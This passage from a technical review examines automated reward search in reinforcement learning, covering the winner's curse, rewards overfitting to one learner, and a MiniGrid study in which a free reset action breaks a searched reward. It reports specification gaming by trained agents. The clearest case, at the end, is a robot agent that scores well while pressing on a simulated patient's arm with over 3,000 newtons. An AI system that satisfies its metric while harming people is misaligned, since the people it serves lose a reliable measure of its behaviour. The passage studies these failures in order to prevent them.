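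To test the dispute, researchers would need to run the search with a simple metric for each task, then have people with access to full records as well as videos audit the trained agents. The search would not use the audit results. They could run the same search with 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates and audit each winner together with a few randomly chosen candidates. If the third view is right, the winners' fidelity should fall as the number of candidates grows, even as their scores rise. If the winners' fidelity is no lower than that of the random candidates, the search does not select against what the metric leaves out.

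Researchers could test the claim about repair by giving two teams the same audit reports. One team would correct the metric, and the other would correct a hand-tuned reward. The researchers would then count how many training runs each team needed before its agent passed a new audit.

In the nearest existing result, Lee and colleagues varied the number of rewards RDA tried in each round. On two tasks, increasing it from one to eight raised average alignment from 0.46 to 0.84 and success from 0.20 to 1.00. But RDA selects rewards using a model's assessment of the agent's behaviour, and another model from the same company rated the alignment, so the two could share errors. A larger test with human auditors looks feasible. RDA's tabletop searches took one to two GPU hours per agent, so searching 1,000 candidates would take 1,000 to 2,000 GPU hours per task.

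## Does a selected reward hold up on new seeds, learners, tasks and exploits?

A reward found by search can perform poorly in later use, even if the task metric measures exactly what the designer wants. The outer loop scores each reward on a few random seeds, one learner, one or two tasks, and a fixed set of agent actions. Designers usually want to use the reward under other conditions too, and its score predicts performance less reliably the more those conditions differ from the ones in the search.

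### Lucky seeds

Suppose that an outer loop tries 100 rewards, all equally good, with a true score of 0.60. It trains only a few agents on each, so the measured scores are noisy, with a standard error of 0.05. The loop picks the reward with the highest measured score, which will be about 0.725 on average. New agents trained on that reward will still average 0.60. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it happens here because the loop picks the reward whose score has the largest upward error.

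If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score is too high by an average of

standard error × c(N)

where c(N) is the average highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

| Equally good candidates | Overstatement, standard error 0.05 | Overstatement, standard error 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.038 |
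| 100 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 0.162 | 0.081 |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates. Reducing it takes many more agents, because halving the standard error requires four times as many per candidate.

In a real search the rewards differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the true scores and the errors both have a standard deviation of 0.05, about half of the lead is genuine. The best of 100 candidates then measures about 0.18 above the average candidate, but its true score is only about 0.09 above the average.

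Noise also favours unreliable rewards. For example, one reward's agents might always score 0.6, while the agents of three others score 0.9 half the time and 0.1 otherwise. The first reward has the higher average, 0.6 compared with 0.5. But if the outer loop trains one agent on each reward, an unreliable reward will score 0.9 and be selected in 87.5% of searches.

The usual remedy is to retrain the finalists on fresh seeds. If there is only one finalist, its new score is free of the winner's curse, because that score played no part in selecting the reward. If there are several and the designer picks the best of them, the winner's score is again too high, though by less. With three equally good finalists and ten seeds each instead of three, the standard error falls from 0.05 to about 0.027, and the winner's score is too high by about 0.023 on average. A final score without this bias then requires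 a third set of seeds.

Luck also affects whole searches. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) ran its own language-model search and Eureka ten times each. It describes finding a good general-purpose reward as a high-variance problem and concludes that a designer needs several searches, ten in this case, to find a strong one. But the best reward from ten searches is also a selected result, so it too needs to be tested on new seeds.

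### The same reward with another learner

A reward can work well on new seeds but only with the learner used in the search. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, call a reward overfitted if it does better than another reward with the learners the designer tried but worse on average across a wider range of learners.

Booth and colleagues tested this on the hunger-and-thirst task of Singh and colleagues, cut into episodes of 200 steps. As in the original, four numbers define a reward. They drew the numbers from a list of nine values and excluded rewards that obviously favoured staying at the water, leaving 5,196 rewards. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward, scored them by the number of steps without hunger, and repeated the experiment with other discount factors and learning rates. In a second test, they trained agents on 107 rewards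 written by experts, with four algorithms including DDQN, a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks.

They used Kendall's τ to compare two rankings of the rewards. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. If there are no ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs of rewards that are in the same order in both rankings.

| Rewards | Learners compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
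|---|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | Q-learning, γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| 5,196 | Q-learning, γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 5,196 | Q-learning, learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 55.5% |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 | 48% |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 | 46% |

A reward that beat another with one learner was therefore little more likely than not to beat it with a different learner.

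Some of this disorder may be noise. Each average comes from ten agents, and the food and water were in random corners. If many rewards perform almost equally well, small errors can change their ranking even when the learner stays the same. Booth and colleagues therefore retested the most extreme cases. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Across 1,000 new agents per setting, its average score was about 94,000 at γ = 0.8 and 13,000 at γ = 0.99, so the discount factor did affect the score.

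Another retest shows the winner's curse. One expert-written reward had averaged 232,055 with DDQN and only 107 with A2C. In 30 new trials, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large, but it had shrunk by almost half, as one would expect of a case chosen for its large gap.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Each had an hour and tried about four rewards. To check for overfitting, the researchers retrained agents on all of each person's rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22 people whose choices they could assess, a discarded reward clearly beat the final choice with at least one of the three algorithms. This is a low bar for overfitting, since one win by any discarded reward is enough.

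More worryingly, in 53% of cases, the best policy for the final reward scored lower on the metric than it should have in at least one arrangement of food and water. One person gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy for that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 per step. Most of the experts had ranked the four conditions from worst to best and given each a number, without working out what the rewards would add up to over time.

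People in this part of the study designed rewards by hand, but much of it applies to automated search. The experiment with 5,196 rewards is already an outer loop, since it trains agents on every candidate and ranks them by a fixed metric. A program that tests hundreds of rewards with one learner also has more chances to fit that learner than a person who tests four. This is harmless if the designer keeps the same learner, and is even the aim, since Singh and colleagues defined the optimal reward for a particular learner. It becomes a problem when the designer upgrades the algorithm or publishes the reward for others to use.

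An automated search can also make the experts' second mistake. It can select a reward that favours drinking forever if the agent runs out of training time before it discovers that behaviour. The reward can then fail with a better learner or more training time.

Booth and colleagues also criticise searches that choose a reward and then keep it fixed while tuning other choices, such as the neural network. Chiang and colleagues did this in their navigation search. If the best reward depends on the network, tuning both together may find a better pair.

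Some learned rewards carry over to new learners. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) learned reward networks with one algorithm and used them to train agents with another. A network learned with Q-learning on a small grid also sped up SARSA, a closely related method, and networks learned with TD3 on two continuous control tasks helped PPO. The networks showed no sign of overfitting to the learner's settings. The lifetime rewards of Zheng and colleagues also helped a learner that was not used to train them.

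The two sets of results are compatible. Booth and colleagues tested whether rewards keep their rank among thousands of others, while the later study looked at whether a learned reward still helps at all. A reward can fall from first place to the middle of the ranking and still work better than training on the metric. The networks that transferred well were also added to the task's own reward, so the new learner always received that reward too.

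### Twelve numbers for four drives

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) tested one searched reward on fresh seeds, on an unfamiliar task and against an exploit. The experiments used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Metoyer published the search procedure and all the main tests in October 2026, before the search produced any results, which rules out choosing the tests to suit the outcome.

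Each candidate reward works like a set of four drives. The agent has a need for new views, for picking things up, for dropping them, and for opening or closing doors and boxes ("toggling"). Every need starts an episode at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The matching event lowers it, and some needs grow back over time. If hₖ is the level of need k and wₖ its weight, then

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

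reward = V before the step − V after the step

The agent earns a reward whenever it relieves a drive with a positive weight. The outer loop chooses twelve numbers, three for each drive: its weight, how much one event relieves it, and how fast it grows back. PPO trained the agents on the sum of this reward and the task's own reward.

Metoyer compared two ways of choosing the numbers. One was CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which Chiang and colleagues had used for their navigation rewards. It draws each new candidate as

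candidate = m + σ × z

where m is the centre of the search, σ the overall step size, and z a random vector whose covariance matrix C sets the shape of the cloud of candidates. After each generation, it adjusts m and C to favour the candidates that ranked best. For instance, if high pickup weights score well only in combination with high toggle weights, the cloud stretches along that diagonal. The method uses the ranking and ignores the size of the differences, so noise does harm by putting candidates in the wrong order.

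CMA-ES ran for 12 generations of ten candidates, and random search drew 120 candidates from the same range. Metoyer used each candidate to train three agents on each of two tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup, in which the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. The task metric was the agent's success rate averaged over all of its training, so agents that learned sooner scored higher. Metoyer then took the three best candidates from each method and used each one to train agents on ten new seeds per task. The search and retraining together took 1,560 training runs of about two million steps each.

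| Finalist | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, first | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES, second | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES, third | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search, first | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search, second | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search, third | 0.510 | 0.619 |

On the retest, the scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell by 0.10 to 0.18, and CMA-ES lost its lead. The winner's curse would explain these drops, but it should also have lowered the scores of the three random-search finalists, which all rose. The two methods used different seeds for the search and for the retest, so the random-search finalists may have drawn easier seeds the second time.

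The final evaluation supports this reading. Metoyer kept the best retested reward from each method and trained 20 more agents on each task. The CMA-ES reward averaged 0.593 over the two tasks, almost exactly its retest score. The random-search reward averaged 0.581, down from 0.632. The two rewards were about equally good on the tasks used for the search.

Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that random search may have kept up because only a few choices mattered. Candidates with positive weights for pickups and toggles tended to do better, as did those in which these two needs did not grow back. A random draw gets each of these four choices right half the time, so about one candidate in 16, or seven or eight in 120, gets all four right.

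### A task the search never saw

The two rewards then faced KeyCorridor, a task with several closed doors. The agent has to open the side room that holds the key, then unlock the door that leads to the target. For comparison, Metoyer trained agents on the task reward alone, on the task reward with a bonus for rarely seen views, and on a reward from an earlier study that Metoyer had designed by hand. The scores, with the number of agents out of 20 that learned to solve the task reliably, were:

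| Reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| Random search | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| Task reward only | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Bonus for new views | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| Hand-designed | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

On the held-out task, the CMA-ES reward clearly beat both generic baselines and the random-search reward. Its advantage over the random-search reward was not apparent from the training-task scores. But the comparison includes only one selected reward from each method, so it can't show that CMA-ES generally finds rewards that transfer better.

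The hand-designed reward did far better still, because it contained information about the task. In KeyCorridor, it counted only picking up the key and opening the locked door, while the searched rewards counted picking up any object and toggling any door. This probably matters because the CMA-ES reward gives a bonus only for the first toggle in an episode. An agent may collect that bonus at the door of the side room and then have no bonus to draw it to the locked door. In UnlockPickup, where the hand-designed reward had no such task-specific events, it did much worse than the CMA-ES reward.

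Metoyer did not test this explanation. The hand-designed reward also differs in that its need for opening doors grows back, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. But if the explanation is right, the search picked a reward that credits one toggle because one was enough in both of its training tasks.

### A free reset

For the last test, Metoyer gave new agents in DoorKey an action that set all four needs to zero without penalty. The action was MiniGrid's "done", which normally does nothing in this task. The search had never included such an action.

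The payoff follows from the reward's formula. The CMA-ES reward has weights of 0.554 for new views, 0.632 for pickups, 0.966 for drops and 0.406 for toggles. All needs start at 0.5, so at the start of an episode

V = 0.5² × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) ≈ 0.64

Pressing "done" lowers V to zero and immediately earns the agent 0.64, while picking up the key for the first time would have earned it about 0.16. The needs for pickups, drops and toggles don't return during the episode, so an agent that has pressed "done" gets no extra reward for finding the key or opening the door. The searched reward therefore no longer guides it to the goal.

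With the reset action available, the average score of agents trained on the searched reward fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number that learned to solve the task fell from 20 out of 20 to 4. Agents trained on the task reward alone had scored 0.286 in the earlier evaluation, so the searched reward was now apparently worse than the task reward alone. The guarantee that a selected reward does no worse than the task reward on the metric covers only the conditions in which the search scored it.

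The reward still favours solving the task. An agent can press "done" in one step, then go to the goal and collect the task reward, which is close to 1 for a quick solution. Even if the solution takes 26 steps, pressing first and then solving the task earns about 1.4 with γ = 0.99. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.64 in an episode, however often it presses. PPO failed to learn the better policy. Late in training, the agents pressed "done" on 7.9% of steps, less than the one step in seven that random play would produce, and their behaviour remained close to random. They collected an average of 0.637 per episode from the searched reward, almost the same as the 0.592 collected by agents without the reset.

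This result weakens the case for restricting a search to rewards that keep the best policy. Metoyer's reward closely resembles potential-based shaping with −V as the potential, leaving out only the discount factor and the rule that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. Adding both would restore the formal guarantee, but the best policy already solved the task, and the agents didn't find it.

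The failure had already occurred with the hand-designed reward. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found that only 2 of 80 agents learned DoorKey with a free reset, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In an easier version of KeyCorridor, 0 of 20 learned with the reset and 20 of 20 without it. Metoyer tentatively suggests that an agent acting at random presses the reset so often that it collects nearly all the available relief without learning anything. The frequent small rewards for pressing may then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

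Penalizing the reset solved the problem when the penalty was large enough. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, 3 of 20 agents learned DoorKey, and with a penalty of 0.1, all 20 did. Metoyer had predicted that 0.1 would be too small. These experiments used one version of PPO, so a learner that explores differently might cope better with an unpenalized reset.

### Selection by results, training on content

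The outer loop selects a reward by the scores of the agents trained with it, which was 0.692 for the CMA-ES reward, without checking what behavior it rewards. The CMA-ES reward trains the agent to produce a fall in V, however it comes about.

This difference had no consequences during the search. The only way to lower V was to see new things, pick up objects, drop them and toggle doors, and in DoorKey and UnlockPickup these events often lead towards the goal. Lowering V and making progress on the task therefore involved much the same behaviour, and the outer loop could not distinguish them. With the reset, they no longer did. A reward and a metric can diverge in this way in any situation the search did not cover, even if the metric is perfect.

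A person can sometimes predict the problem by reading the reward. Metoyer predicted the collapse before the test from the sign of V at the start of an episode, which follows from the four weights. The good result on KeyCorridor did not reveal the problem. Being able to predict a flaw this way is an advantage of a reward with twelve parameters over a neural network, where the designer would have to search for such a flaw by experiment.

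The study covers only three tasks in tiny grid worlds, with one held-out task and one exploit, and Metoyer tried the reset only on the CMA-ES reward in DoorKey. But the collapse is far too large to be due to chance, and the mechanism doesn't depend on how the search found the reward. Computing for the whole project cost roughly $30, so repeating it with many more tasks and exploits should be affordable.

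### Widening the search

Metoyer concludes that "a selection environment can only select against failures it contains." The obvious response is to put more into it.

One way to look for a reward that holds up under new conditions is to select it on varied tasks. Usaratniwart and colleagues trained simulated robots in a single environment, but used CMA-ES to choose reward weights by the agents' average score in 25 others. In those 25, physical properties such as mass or friction ranged from 0.1 to 3 times their normal value. They tested the final agents in 100 new environments from the same range. They compared their method with ordinary PPO in the single environment and with domain randomization, which trained agents directly in all 26.

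| Robot | PPO, one environment | Domain randomization | Searched reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

Agents trained with a searched reward beat ordinary PPO on all four robots and were competitive with domain randomization. They usually coped when one physical property went beyond the range used in the search, but their scores dropped sharply when two did at once.

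It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the reward. In each of up to 100 generations, the search trained 60 copies of an agent and used the copy that did best in the 25 environments as the starting point for the next generation. Usaratniwart and colleagues point out that this selection could improve the agent even if the reward never changed. Running the same procedure with a fixed reward would show how much the changes to the reward contributed.

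Variety helps only if the tasks differ in the right way. DoorKey and UnlockPickup share a short key-and-door sequence, and Metoyer recommends adding tasks with several doors or distracting objects. Transfer was uneven in a related kind of search. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) used a language model to evolve programs that modify a reinforcement learning system, then tested the winning programs on tasks they had not been evolved on. One program improved on the baseline in six of eight tasks and another in only two. Programs that applied a fixed formula transferred better than those that relied on running statistics. Each result comes from a single program, so these results are weak evidence about which training tasks are best.

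A second way is to include exploits the designer can anticipate. If the outer loop had also trained agents in a version of DoorKey with the reset action, the CMA-ES reward would have scored 0.136 there and probably lost. Metoyer's twelve-number format allows rewards that discourage the reset. One example has weights of 0.5 for pickups and toggles and −1 for views and drops, lets one pickup or toggle empty its need, and keeps the other two needs fixed at 0.5. V then starts at −0.25, so the first press of the reset gives the agent −0.25, while the first pickup and the first toggle each give it 0.125. This reward is invented, and nobody has trained an agent on it, but a search that included the reset could select a reward like it for discouraging the exploit.

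The weakness of this approach is that designers have to think of the exploit first. People who try to break the system can help, as the professional testers did when they found a way to beat the capture-the-flag agents on a fixed map. But once the search includes an exploit, success against it is no longer evidence that the reward will resist unfamiliar ones. A designer who knows of ten exploits might use seven in the search and keep three for a final test.

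Held-out tests show how far to trust a reward only if the designer doesn't use them to choose between rewards. If a designer tries 100 searched rewards on the held-out task and keeps the best, that task has become part of the search, and the winning score tends to overstate how good the reward is (the winner's curse).

Search methods need held-out tests, as do the rewards they find. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) put published language-model searches into a common framework and tested 30 design choices, some of them new, across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped, among them ranking rewards by task success and giving the language model a summary of the feedback. Many of the others had looked promising to their inventors but did not consistently help with other tasks and methods.

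The researchers then improved the Reward Design Agent of Lee and colleagues by trying 24 configurations on four robot-arm tasks. The resulting method and a close variant ranked first and second among the methods compared on 21 tasks. They still ranked first and second when the researchers excluded the seven tasks used at any point in development, so the improvement did not depend on tuning to those tasks.

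Those rankings still rely on each benchmark's own score. In one task, a robot has to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. An agent trained on a searched reward earned at least 75% of the benchmark's score, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.
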